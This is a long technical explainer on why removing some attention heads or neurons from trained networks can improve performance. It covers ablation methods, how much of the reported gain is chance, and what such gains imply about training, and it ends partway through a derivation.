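# Trained network components whose removal improves performance

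## What a component is and what removing it means

Deleting part of a trained neural network usually makes its performance worse, but now and then the performance improves. SmolLM3, a small open language model, answered 70.4% of a set of arithmetic questions correctly, and 83.5% once researchers had silenced at most three of its 576 attention heads, as Nguyen, Bair and Kolter found in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026). Nobody retrained the model in between. (An attention head is a small unit that copies information from earlier positions in a text to the current one.)

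Those heads may resemble selfish genes, which persist because of their own effect on what is passed on, even though the whole does worse for having them. Or training may have stopped too early, and more of it would have repaired the heads or shrunk them away. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda leaned towards something like the second explanation in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). Nanda expected networks to contain "vestigial organs" that helped early in training and then outlived their use, but knew of no concrete example at the time. Nguyen and colleagues leave the cause in SmolLM3 open. Choosing between the explanations requires knowing what training improves and what "silencing" a head does, and the effect of silencing is surprisingly hard to specify.

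### How a transformer arrives at a prediction

SmolLM3 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. At each position the network holds a vector, a long list of numbers that initially represents the token there. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, a later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

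Layers come in two kinds, which alternate. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. For each position, a head assigns a weight $\alpha_i$ to every position $i$ it can draw on, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs

$$W_O \sum_i \alpha_i W_V x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that belong to that head. The weights settle where the information comes from, and the matrices settle what the head copies and in what form. The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately, and its output is a sum with one term per neuron.

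It makes sense to talk about removing one piece of a network because the pieces add their outputs to a running sum. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, uses "component" for basically any part that takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it, such as a layer, a head or a neuron. Here the word also covers a direction within a weight matrix, meaning one pattern of input and output that a researcher can subtract from the matrix without changing the rest.

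After the last layer, the network rescales the final vector to a standard size (a step called normalisation) and multiplies it by one more matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token. To turn logits into probabilities, the network raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three candidate tokens become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would not change them.

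A component can therefore influence the prediction directly, by raising or lowering a token's logit through its own term in the sum, or indirectly, by supplying information that later components use.

### What training lowers

Training scores each prediction by its cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. For the three candidates above, the loss is 0.41 if the favourite was correct and 2.41 if the outsider was. The average loss over one prediction of each kind would be 1.41. Confident mistakes produce large losses, such as 6.9 when the network gave the correct token a probability of 0.001. Researchers often report the average loss as perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of that loss. Lower is better for both measures.

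The network starts with random weights. Gradient descent then computes, for every weight at once, how the average loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss:

$$\theta^{n+1} = \theta^n - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^n).$$

Here $\theta^n$ is all the weights after $n$ steps, $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient (the list of slopes) and $\eta$ is the size of the step. For a toy network with one weight $w$ and loss $(w-3)^2$, starting at $w=0$ with $\eta=0.1$, the slope is −6, so the first step moves the weight to 0.6 and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. The second step moves the weight to 1.08. The steps shrink as the weight nears 3, which is called a stationary point because the slope there is zero and training no longer changes the weight.

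Language models train on all kinds of text, including recipes, computer code and arithmetic. Gradient descent lowers a single total loss over all of it.

### Ways of switching a component off

Ablation means switching off a component of a trained network, without retraining, and measuring what changes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) loosely compares it to a genetic knockout experiment, in which biologists disable a gene and observe the effect on the organism. The comparison is limited because the network's later layers still need a vector of numbers as input at every position, so researchers who remove a head must replace its output with something, and there are several options.

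Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, do this by multiplying the output of head $h$ by a variable $\xi_h$, which is 1 to keep the head and 0 to remove it. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference collection of texts. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on a different, randomly chosen text. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, kept the head running but made its attention uniform, giving each of the $L$ input tokens a weight of $1/L$. They did this to discard the learned attention pattern while information kept flowing through the head as before.

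*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a constant part (its average) and a part that varies with the input. Zeroing the output deletes both parts, while mean ablation deletes only the varying part.

These differences can change whether removing a head appears to help. The ablation gain is performance without the component minus performance with it, so a positive number means removal helps. (For a loss, where lower is better, the gain is the loss with the component minus the loss without it.) Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and the rest of the network gives them equal logits. The head's output on this prompt puts the right answer's logit 1 ahead. The same head's outputs on the reference texts would have put it 0 ahead half the time and 4 ahead the other half, an average of 2. The prompt has four tokens, and the head attends to only one of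 them. Copying from each of the other three would have produced leads of 3, 1 and 1.

| What stands in for the head's output | Lead of the right answer | Its probability | Loss | Ablation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (head intact) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | – |
| Zeros | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.38 |
| Its mean over the reference texts | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | +0.19 |
| Its output on a random reference text | 0 or 4 | 0.50 or 0.98 | 0.36 on average | −0.04 |
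| Its output with uniform attention | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | +0.11 |

The head looks useful under zero ablation and harmful under mean ablation, and both results are correct because they use different baselines. Zero ablation compares the head's output on this prompt with no output, while mean ablation compares it with the head's average output over the reference texts, and the average output happened to be better. That average depends on which reference texts are chosen. If they had all been prompts like this one, with the head always supplying a lead of 1, mean ablation would have changed nothing.

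Something similar happens in real networks, through a less obvious mechanism. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model, and found that zeroing it could raise the logit of the correct token even where the head's direct effect was to raise that logit. This happens because the final normalisation step divides the running sum by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the sum, so the network divides by less. Suppose the correct logit is 15, of which the head supplies 0.2, and the divisor shrinks by about 2%. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.8, or about 15.1. The effect was generally weaker with the other kinds of ablation. Because the smaller divisor scales up all the logits by roughly the same factor, it sharpens whatever prediction the network was already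 making. That lowers the loss where the prediction was right and raises it where it was wrong, but it hardly changes which token ranks first, so it is unlikely to explain a gain in accuracy like SmolLM3's.

Ablating a component also changes the output of later ones. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, changes elsewhere in the network have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair. The amount is noisy from token to token, and on some tokens it exceeds the head's original contribution, so the prediction is better than with the head in place.

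### The constant that zeroing takes away

A head that always adds the same vector gives later layers no information about the input, but those layers were trained with the vector present and may depend on it. The most striking evidence of such dependence concerns individual numbers in the running sum, not heads. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that up to four values in LLaMA2-7B's running sum are thousands of times larger than the typical one, and that their size barely depends on the text. Setting these values to zero at the layer where they first appear made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five question sets from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages left perplexity on Wikipedia text unchanged at 5.47.

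The effect of zeroing massive activations depends on the model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a wide range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Zeroing raised perplexity from 7.26 to 18,441 in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. They found no clear indicator of which models would collapse.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, have a useful way of putting the general problem. Ablation does damage by deletion, when it takes away information about the input, and by what they call spoofing, when the replacement value throws off the later layers, either by resembling the signal for some other input or by producing a combination that never came up in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum they search for the constant that does the least harm, and call the result optimal ablation. They tried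 it on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, the optimal constant did only 11.1% of the damage that zeroing did. So most of what zeroing seemed to reveal about the importance of a typical component there was spoofing. (Their main measure is the distance from the intact model's own predictions, and it can't register an improvement at all, because the intact model agrees perfectly with itself. Anyone looking for gains has to compare with the correct answers.)

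Spurious damage from zeroing can hide the fact that a component's response to the input makes performance worse. A gain under zeroing may also come from removing an unhelpful constant rather than the component's response to the input. Running mean ablation as well is an easy check, because it leaves the constant in place. The two methods sometimes give similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on grade-school word problems by 40.6 points with zero ablation and by 36.3 with mean ablation. That experiment tested for harm, though, and the results may still differ for heads whose removal improves performance.

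A coding error can also make an ablation remove the wrong thing. The code for an attention layer usually stacks the outputs of all the heads and mixes them in one matrix multiplication. Zeroing a slice of the result after this mixing removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this error with the correct procedure on a copying task and found almost no correlation (0.057) between the effects that the two procedures assigned to each head. The two procedures' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Nguyen and colleagues correctly zeroed SmolLM3's heads before the mixing.

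### Better at what?

Even a correctly measured gain is a gain on some particular yardstick, and four of them are easy to confuse.

Gradient descent lowers the training loss, averaged over all the training text. If deleting a component lowers that loss further, training missed an improvement in the very quantity it was meant to reduce. For chat models, it is a little less clear which loss to judge by, since developers first train a model to predict text and then fine-tune it on a narrower objective. A head may therefore have been shaped largely by a loss that the final stage no longer used.

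Loss on new data of the same kind is calculated with the same formula as training loss, but on text that the network has not trained on. The two losses diverge when the network memorises its training text. A component that stores details of particular training passages lowers the training loss but leaves the loss on new text unchanged or raises it. Deleting that component could therefore improve performance on new text even though it raises the training loss.

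Accuracy on one task, which Nguyen and colleagues measured, is much further from the joint training objective. One task is only a small part of that objective. Suppose arithmetic makes up 1% of the training text, and deleting a head lowers the loss on arithmetic by 0.5 but raises it by 0.01 on everything else. The average loss still rises by about 0.005, despite the large gain on arithmetic. Accuracy also records only whether each answer is right or wrong. In a choice between two answers, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a wrong answer into a right one but barely changes the loss. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.60 raises the loss about tenfold and leaves the accuracy unchanged.

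Finally, performance can be measured on data of a different kind from the training data. Performance on such data isn't measured during training, so removing a component could improve it even if training had worked perfectly. Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from a translation model and from a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and scored each model on its ordinary test set and on one from a different domain. For both models, the effects of removing a head on the two test sets had a correlation above 0.5. So if removing a head improves performance on one kind of text, removing it is more likely than average to improve performance on another, though there are many exceptions.

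## Measured gains from removing heads and neurons, and how many are chance

Researchers have reported gains from removing attention heads since 2019. They usually find these gains by removing each head in turn and picking the best result. This procedure will find a gain even if no head is harmful, because any change to the network shifts its test score slightly. Chance could explain most of the early gains, but not the largest recent ones.

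### The first measurements

Michel and colleagues zeroed individual attention heads in a model that translates English into French, testing all 96 heads in its encoder, the half that processes the English sentence. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. To see how much each change depended on the particular test sentences, they rescored both versions of the model on 1,000 random resamples of those sentences. Only 8 of the 96 heads made a significant difference, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. Removing four of them lowered BLEU, while removing the other four raised it by 0.15, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.24.

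Those are small numbers. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model while continuing to train the encoder, and lost only 0.15 BLEU. They considered that loss minor, and a gain of the same size is about as minor. The heads they removed were dispensable, but removing them didn't improve the score.

Kovaleva and colleagues found larger gains in BERT, an early Google language model with 144 heads, after fine-tuning it separately for seven language tasks. They made the attention of one head at a time uniform, and on every task, doing this to at least one of the heads raised the score. The best gain from a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B, a test of rating how similar two sentences are, to 1.2 points on MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases. Making the attention of all twelve heads in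 the first layer uniform raised the score by 3.2 points on RTE, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

These gains amount to very few answers. Kovaleva and colleagues scored the models on validation data. RTE's validation set has 277 sentence pairs, so a gain of 3.2 points is 9 more correct answers. MRPC's has 408, so a gain of 1.2 points in accuracy is 5 more. They also picked the best heads and layers using the same pairs that supplied the scores.

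### How large a gain luck produces

Even if a head is neither useful nor harmful on balance, removing it turns some of a model's wrong answers right and some of its right answers wrong. Suppose a test has $n$ questions, and removing the head flips a fraction $f$ of the answers, with each flip equally likely to go either way. The net gain is then the sum of $fn$ coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1. Its standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from zero, is $\sqrt{fn}$ questions.

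If removing a head flips 10% of the answers on a 500-question test, 50 answers change, and the net change in score due to chance has a standard deviation of about 7 questions, or 1.4 points. A gain of 3.5 points would be impressive for a head chosen in advance, because luck would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. But a researcher who tries 100 such heads and reports the best one should expect a gain of about 3.5 points from luck alone, because the largest of 100 independent draws lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above zero.

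| Answers that flip | Standard deviation of the gain | Expected largest gain among 100 heads with no true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (10 questions) | 3.2 questions | 8 questions, 1.6 points |
| 5% (25 questions) | 5.0 questions | 13 questions, 2.5 points |
| 10% (50 questions) | 7.1 questions | 18 questions, 3.5 points |
| 20% (100 questions) | 10.0 questions | 25 questions, 5.0 points |

Trying more heads increases the gain expected by chance only a little. With 1,000 harmless heads, if removing each one flips 10% of answers between right and wrong, the expected best gain is 4.6 points. Lengthening the test has a much larger effect. On 10,000 questions, the best of 100 harmless heads would gain only about 0.8 points.

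BERT's gains are within this range. If disabling a layer flipped 10% of the answers on RTE, the best of twelve layers with no true effect would gain 8 or 9 pairs, and the observed gain was 9. On MRPC, if disabling a head flipped 2% of the answers, the best of 144 harmless heads would gain about 7 pairs, more than the 5 observed. Kovaleva and colleagues don't report the share of answers that flipped, so this doesn't prove that the gains were luck, but chance could explain them even if no head was harmful.

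On MRPC and RTE, disabling a head chosen at random also improved the score on average. Choosing the best head can't explain that, but luck in the intact model's score could, because every comparison uses the same baseline. Suppose a test contains 60 questions so close that any small change to the network amounts to tossing a coin for each. If the intact model happened to get 25 of them right instead of the expected 30, removing almost any head will seem to gain about 5 questions. This explanation is plausible because the average gain appeared on only two of the seven tests, both of them small.

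The four gains in the translation model are better evidence. If no head's removal had a real effect, about one of the 96 heads would still pass the 1% significance threshold by chance, and it would be as likely to show a loss as a gain. The expected number of false gains is therefore about 0.5, compared with the four observed. If the 96 comparisons were independent, four or more false gains would occur only about 0.15% of the time.

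However, all 96 comparisons share one intact model and one set of sentences, so false gains tend to come in clusters. Removing a head raised BLEU in 71 of the 96 cases, and the median change was +0.04. It would be surprising if three quarters of a trained encoder's heads did harm. More likely, the intact model scored slightly low on these sentences by chance, and one or more of the four heads still lowers BLEU a little on this kind of news text. This test alone can't identify which of the four do.

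In another experiment by Michel and colleagues, gains of this size disappeared on average when the models were scored on new data. The model has 18 attention layers, including those in the half that writes the French. In each layer in turn, they removed every head except the one that worked best alone on a set of news sentences from 2013. On those same sentences, 9 of the 18 reduced models beat the intact one, by up to 0.24 BLEU. On sentences from 2014, only 3 did, by at most 0.09 BLEU, and none of those gains was significant. The average change for the nine models that had gained on the 2013 sentences went from +0.13 to −0.17. Differences between the two sets of sentences may explain some of that fall, but a fall is what one would expect if those nine had gained by chance.

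### Filters in image classifiers

The largest early gain came from an image classifier. Image networks use filters, each of which computes how strongly one pattern is present at every place in a picture. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) wanted to measure each filter's contribution while allowing for interactions between filters, which removing them one at a time can miss. Suppose a classifier scores 70% without filters A and B, and 60% with either or both. Removing only one of them gains nothing, because the other still holds the score at 60%, even though both are harmful.

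Their solution is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. For filter $i$ in a network with the set of filters $N$, it is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}},$$

where $V(S)$ is the score of the network when only the filters in $S$ are active. This is the average difference that filter $i$ makes when the filters join the network one by one in a random order. In the example, A costs 10 points if it joins before B and nothing if it joins after, so its Shapley value is −5, and so is B's. No one could try every combination in a real network. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values by removing filters in random orders and recording how the score changed at each step. For each removal they used mean ablation, averaging over a set of images.

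A network with 2,976 filters was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to classify faces as male or female. It was 98% accurate on photographs from the same collection. On PPB, a set of faces balanced by gender and skin colour, its accuracy was 84.9% overall and 54.7% for Black women. Removing the filters with the most negative Shapley values on PPB raised overall accuracy to 91.7% and accuracy for Black women to 81.9%.

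Ghorbani and Zou chose the filters by their effect on PPB and then measured the gain on PPB too, so the gain is probably inflated. Still, a rise of 27 points for one group is much too large to come from a few predictions changing by chance. But the gain was on faces unlike those in the training data, and accuracy on CelebA fell slightly. The filters helped a little on the training photographs, so nothing in training favored removing them.

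They made a similar trade with images that an attacker had subtly altered to fool a classifier. Removing 16 filters from Inception-v3, a larger network, cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74% to 67%. (An attacker who knew about the missing filters could still design a new attack.)

### Picking the best head for each subject

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, zeroed single heads in four language models that solve mathematical problems. They tried every head in four layers of each model and tested each version on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems in seven subjects. In their most striking example, removing one head from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, raised its accuracy in counting and probability from 63% to 79%.

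MATH500 has only 38 problems in that subject, so the gain is 6 problems. The four layers contain 48 heads. If removing a head flipped 20% of the answers, the best of 48 harmless heads would gain about 6 problems on average by chance. The 20% figure is an assumption, but it is plausible because the model writes long solutions, and a small change early in a solution can alter everything after it.

In another layer of the same model, removing one head raised accuracy in counting and probability even further, to 82%, or 7 more problems. But the total over all seven subjects rose only from about 370 problems to about 375, because the model did worse in several others. For most of the other heads in that layer, removal changed the total by between nine fewer problems and seven more. These changes look very much like noise around an unchanged average.

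Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen also argue that the gains are consistent because they appear in all four models across subjects and layers. But they plot the accuracy of the best modified version in each layer minus the accuracy of the intact model. With 12 to 32 heads to choose from in a layer, that difference would nearly always be positive even if no head did any harm. The evidence that some removals reduce accuracy is much stronger. Zeroing one head in the first layer of the same small model cut its accuracy in algebra from 91% to 6%, a drop too large to be explained by noise in the test.

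They then trained a separate program to choose which head to remove for each question and tested it on new problems. It beat both removing random heads and sampling several answers from the intact model. They counted a problem as solved if any of $N$ attempts was correct, so with more than one attempt the score can rise simply because different removals produce more varied answers, even if none of the altered models is better than the intact one.

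Gains are still sometimes measured on the same data used to select the components for removal. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) studies how pruning reduces word-for-word reproduction of training text. It reports that removing heads sometimes improved language modelling too, but on the benchmark used to identify those heads.

### Interference that depends on other heads

Testing heads one at a time also assumes that being harmful is a property of a single head. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, tested this by attaching an adjustable gate to every head in four Llama 3 models from Meta. A gate of 1 leaves the head's output alone, 0 removes it, and values in between shrink it. They kept the model's own weights fixed and adjusted only the gates $G$, by gradient descent on

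$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) - \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h).$$

The first term is the loss on a task, where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the correct continuation. The second term weakly pushes all the gates towards 1 if $\lambda$ is positive and towards 0 if it is negative, because $\sigma^{-1}$ rises as a gate opens.

They first fitted the gates without any nudge, then continued the fitting from there twice, once with a nudge to open and once with a nudge to close. A head facilitates the task if its gate stays open despite the nudge to close, interferes if its gate closes despite the nudge to open, and is irrelevant if its gate follows the nudge both times. They ran this on mathematics, grammar and common-sense questions, with ten random seeds for each task and model.

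Whether a head counted as interfering varied widely between runs. Depending on the model and task, between 13.8% and 59.2% of heads interfered in at least one run, but only 0.0% to 1.3% did so in all ten. The 1.3% came from a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics and amounts to about 9 of its 672 heads. By contrast, up to 38.3% of heads consistently facilitated mathematics.

Nam and colleagues conclude that the same head can help or interfere depending on which others are active. This could happen if two heads correct the same bias and one correction is enough. With both active, the model overcorrects, so removing either one helps, but then removing the other does harm. Which head is labeled "interfering" depends on which gate happens to close first.

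Their check on the labels has the same limitation. Closing the gates of interfering heads raised the probability of the correct text, but they measured this in the gated network, where many other heads were already shrunk or missing. Removing one of those heads from the intact model might produce no gain.

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) tentatively attributes gains in models that complete computer code to competition between circuits, or groups of components that work together. Zeroing a few heads with extreme SHAP values, which are related to Shapley values, produced up to 271 more correct predictions in a 15-billion-parameter model. The gains came from zeroing heads with strongly positive values as well as strongly negative ones, which makes the sign a doubtful guide to which heads are helpful and which are harmful. In smaller models, zeroing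 a hundred or more of these heads made performance collapse.

### Gains on fresh questions

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter provide the strongest evidence that some gains are real, because they used one set of questions to choose which heads to remove and another to measure the gain. They searched three small open models with about 3 billion parameters each: SmolLM3 and Qwen2.5-3B, which both have 576 heads, and Llama-3.2-3B, which has 672. The four tasks were arithmetic, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a short description) and MBPP (writing short Python programs).

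For each model and task, they zeroed each head on its own and measured accuracy on the discovery questions, 2,000 for most tasks and 374 for MBPP. They kept the ten heads whose removal helped most, tried all 165 pairs and trios of those ten, and picked the best set of one, two or three heads. If two sets improved accuracy equally, they chose the one that turned fewer right answers wrong. They waited until they had chosen a set before running it on the test questions.

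A search like this will select some heads whose removal helped on the discovery questions only by chance. Those chance gains don't carry over to the test questions, so removing a set of heads chosen purely by luck would not improve the test score on average. Each model and task gets only one final test, so the result needs no correction for picking the best of many.

The gains on the test questions still contain sampling noise, and the published results don't include error bars or the number of flipped answers. A net gain of $g$ questions from $k$ flips is more than two standard deviations above zero if $k$ is smaller than $g^2/4$. SmolLM3's gain on MBPP is 8 problems, so it meets this threshold only if fewer than 16 of the 500 answers flipped, or about 3%. The last column of the table gives this limit for every result.

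| Model | Task | Intact | Heads removed | Gain in points | Gain in questions | Gain could be luck if more than this share of answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Arithmetic | 70.40% | 83.50% | +13.10 | 131 of 1,000 | over 100% |
| SmolLM3 | BoolQ | 82.57% | 84.92% | +2.35 | 77 of 3,270 | 45% |
| SmolLM3 | HellaSwag | 75.75% | 77.05% | +1.29 | 130 of 10,042 | 42% |
| SmolLM3 | MBPP | 50.40% | 52.00% | +1.60 | 8 of 500 | 3% |
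| Qwen2.5-3B | Arithmetic | 89.50% | 90.90% | +1.40 | 14 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | BoolQ | 80.21% | 82.35% | +2.14 | 70 of 3,270 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HellaSwag | 75.02% | 76.66% | +1.63 | 164 of 10,042 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MBPP | 60.40% | 62.20% | +1.80 | 9 of 500 | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Arithmetic | 68.00% | 74.30% | +6.30 | 63 of 1,000 | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | BoolQ | 78.72% | 81.25% | +2.54 | 83 of 3,270 | 53% |
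| Llama-3.2-3B | HellaSwag | 71.64% | 73.78% | +2.14 | 215 of 10,042 | over 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MBPP | 47.80% | 53.00% | +5.20 | 26 of 500 | 34% |

Nine of the twelve gains are almost certainly real, because chance could explain them only if at least a third of all answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. On BoolQ, where the models already get about four in five answers right, nearly every wrong answer would have to become right, and almost as many right answers would have to become wrong. The other three gains, Qwen's 14 sums and the 8 and 9 programs on MBPP, could each be due to chance if 3% to 5% of answers changed. But all twelve results are gains, which would happen only about once in 4,000 times if none of the removals had any real effect and the twelve tests were independent.

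The removal eliminated 44% of SmolLM3's arithmetic errors, whereas most of the other real gains were error reductions of between 3% and 14%. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter ran the model with its step-by-step reasoning mode off, and the model might avoid many of the same errors with that mode on.

They caution that they haven't established how stable the results are across different discovery samples. If many heads have similar small effects, a fresh sample of 2,000 questions could lead to a different trio with a similar gain. That would leave the gain intact but make it harder to point to particular heads as the harmful ones. Their search can also miss combinations like filters A and B above, because it starts from the effects of single heads, so larger gains may exist. (The paper also proves that training on conflicting tasks can produce harmful heads in a simplified model.)

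### From one dataset to another

Gains that persist on new questions of the same kind may not persist on other datasets. Michel and colleagues found a correlation of more than 0.5 between the effects of removing a head on two datasets. But that correlation covers all the heads, including the few whose removal does serious damage, probably on both datasets. Those few heads could produce the whole correlation even if every gain were noise.

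*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a study of heads that matter for retrieving information across languages, provides more direct evidence. Its control experiment removed random heads from Llama-3.1-8B and measured the effect on XQuAD, which asks the same questions about short passages in several languages. The score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, rose by 1.21 points in English and 2.20 in German but fell by 7.89 in Chinese. On a set of mathematical word problems, random removal lowered accuracy in all four languages tested, including from 48% to 14% in Swahili. In Qwen2.5-7B, random removal lowered the XQuAD scores in all three languages.

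Random removals can raise a model's score on one test by two points while doing great damage on others. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter's gains on BoolQ and HellaSwag are about that size. Separate test questions show that those gains aren't luck, but a comparison with random sets of heads would be needed to show that they come from the particular heads chosen. This is less of a worry for SmolLM3's arithmetic because the gain is larger. It is unclear how far that gain extends, since the discovery and test questions came from the same collection of sums. Rewording the sums would help to separate heads that impair the model's arithmetic from heads that impair its answers to one style of question.

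## What a gain from removal implies about training

Removing a few heads improved SmolLM3's arithmetic, but its developers didn't train it on arithmetic alone. A head that causes some arithmetic errors may still lower the overall training loss, in which case we should expect gradient descent to keep it. A component whose removal lowers the training loss itself would be more surprising. Basic calculus shows when that can happen.

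### Turning a component down gradually

Ablation removes a component in one jump, whereas gradient descent changes weights in small steps. We can compare the two by multiplying the component's output by a number $\alpha$, which is 1 when the component is intact and 0 when it is removed. Mozer and Smolensky gave every unit a multiplier like this in *Skeletonization*, a late-1980s paper on trimming small networks.

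Let $L(\alpha)$ be the training loss with the dial at $\alpha$ and all the weights unchanged. The ablation gain in training loss is then $L(1) - L(0)$.

A component adds to the running sum through its output weights $w$, which for an attention head are the entries of $W_O$. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ has the same effect as multiplying each of these weights by $\alpha$, so the chain rule gives the slope of the curve at the intact setting:

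$$L'(1) = \sum_i w_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}.$$

The slope of the loss with respect to a component's scale is the inner product of the component's output weights with their gradient. If a component had two output weights, 2 and −1, with gradients of 0.03 and 0.01, the slope would be 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. Scaling the component's output down by 1% would lower the loss by about 0.0005.

At a stationary point all the gradients are zero, so the slope of the loss with respect to each component's strength is zero too. Training has already adjusted every component's strength until a slight change in either direction makes almost no difference to the loss. If a head did harm in proportion to its strength, gradient descent would have kept shrinking it.

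A slope of zero doesn't mean that the component is unimportant. To save computation, Mozer and Smolensky used the slope to estimate how much the error would rise without each unit. They trained one network on a rule that covered 15 of 16 cases, plus one exception. Using the squared error that the network was trained on, they estimated a rise of 0.033 for the exception's unit and only 0.029 for the rule's, because the network had learned the rule so well that the slopes on those 15 cases had almost vanished. When they switched to the absolute error, whose slope doesn't fade in this way, they got 1.49 for the rule and 0.17 for the exception.

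### The cost of removal near a minimum

When the slope is zero, the next thing to look at is the curvature. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), used it to decide which weights a network could do without. If training has reached a minimum and the loss is roughly quadratic around it, setting a single weight $w$ to zero raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2} h w^2,$$

where $h$ is the curvature of the loss in that weight. Curvature can't be negative at a minimum, so the estimated cost can't be either. For the toy loss $(w-3)^2$, the curvature is 2 and the minimum is at $w = 3$, so the formula gives a cost of 9. That is exactly right, because the toy loss really is quadratic.

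Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten digits. Adding up the estimated rise in error from deleting each weight predicted the training error well until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30%. Beyond that the prediction became less accurate, partly because the formula treats each weight separately. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which presents a rival method called Optimal Brain Surgeon, criticises *Optimal Brain Damage* for leaving out the interactions between weights.

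Removing a head deletes thousands of weights at once, so interactions between them matter a great deal. With interactions included, the estimated increase in loss is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} h_{ij} w_i w_j$, where $h_{ij}$ measures how changing one weight alters the slope of the loss with respect to another. This sum can't be negative at a minimum, so interactions can change the size of the estimated increase but can't turn it into a decrease. Interactions between heads can also be large. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing four first-layer heads one at a time raised a transformer's loss on new text by 0.006, 0.034, 0.009 and 0.019, a total of 0.068. Removing all four together raised it by 0.117.

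In *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied the same reasoning to dials on heads and neurons. They assumed that training had converged, dropped the slope, and approximated the curvature by the average of the squared slopes on individual examples. A squared slope is never negative, so their method never predicts that a removal will improve performance. It can find heads that hardly matter but can't identify harmful ones. The score that Michel and colleagues used for pruning has the same limitation because it averages absolute slopes.

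All of these estimates describe the curve near $\alpha = 1$, but removal sets $\alpha = 0$, where the quadratic approximation may be poor.

### Components that act directly on the logits

The conclusion also holds for complete removal if the component acts only on the logits. The proof is original to this report and relies on standard facts.

Suppose that no later layer uses the component's output, and that the final normalisation step divides by a fixed number. The component then adds some amount $d_k$ to the logit of each token $k$, and the rest of the network supplies $r_k$. With the dial at $\alpha$, the loss on a prediction whose correct token is $y$ is

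$$\ell(\alpha) = \log \sum_k e^{r_k + \alpha d_k} - (r_y + \alpha d_y).$$

The part in brackets is a straight line in $\alpha$, so all the curvature comes from the logarithm. Its second derivative is

$$\ell''(\alpha) = \sum_k p_k (d_k - \bar d)^2, \qquad \bar d = \sum_k p_k d_k,$$

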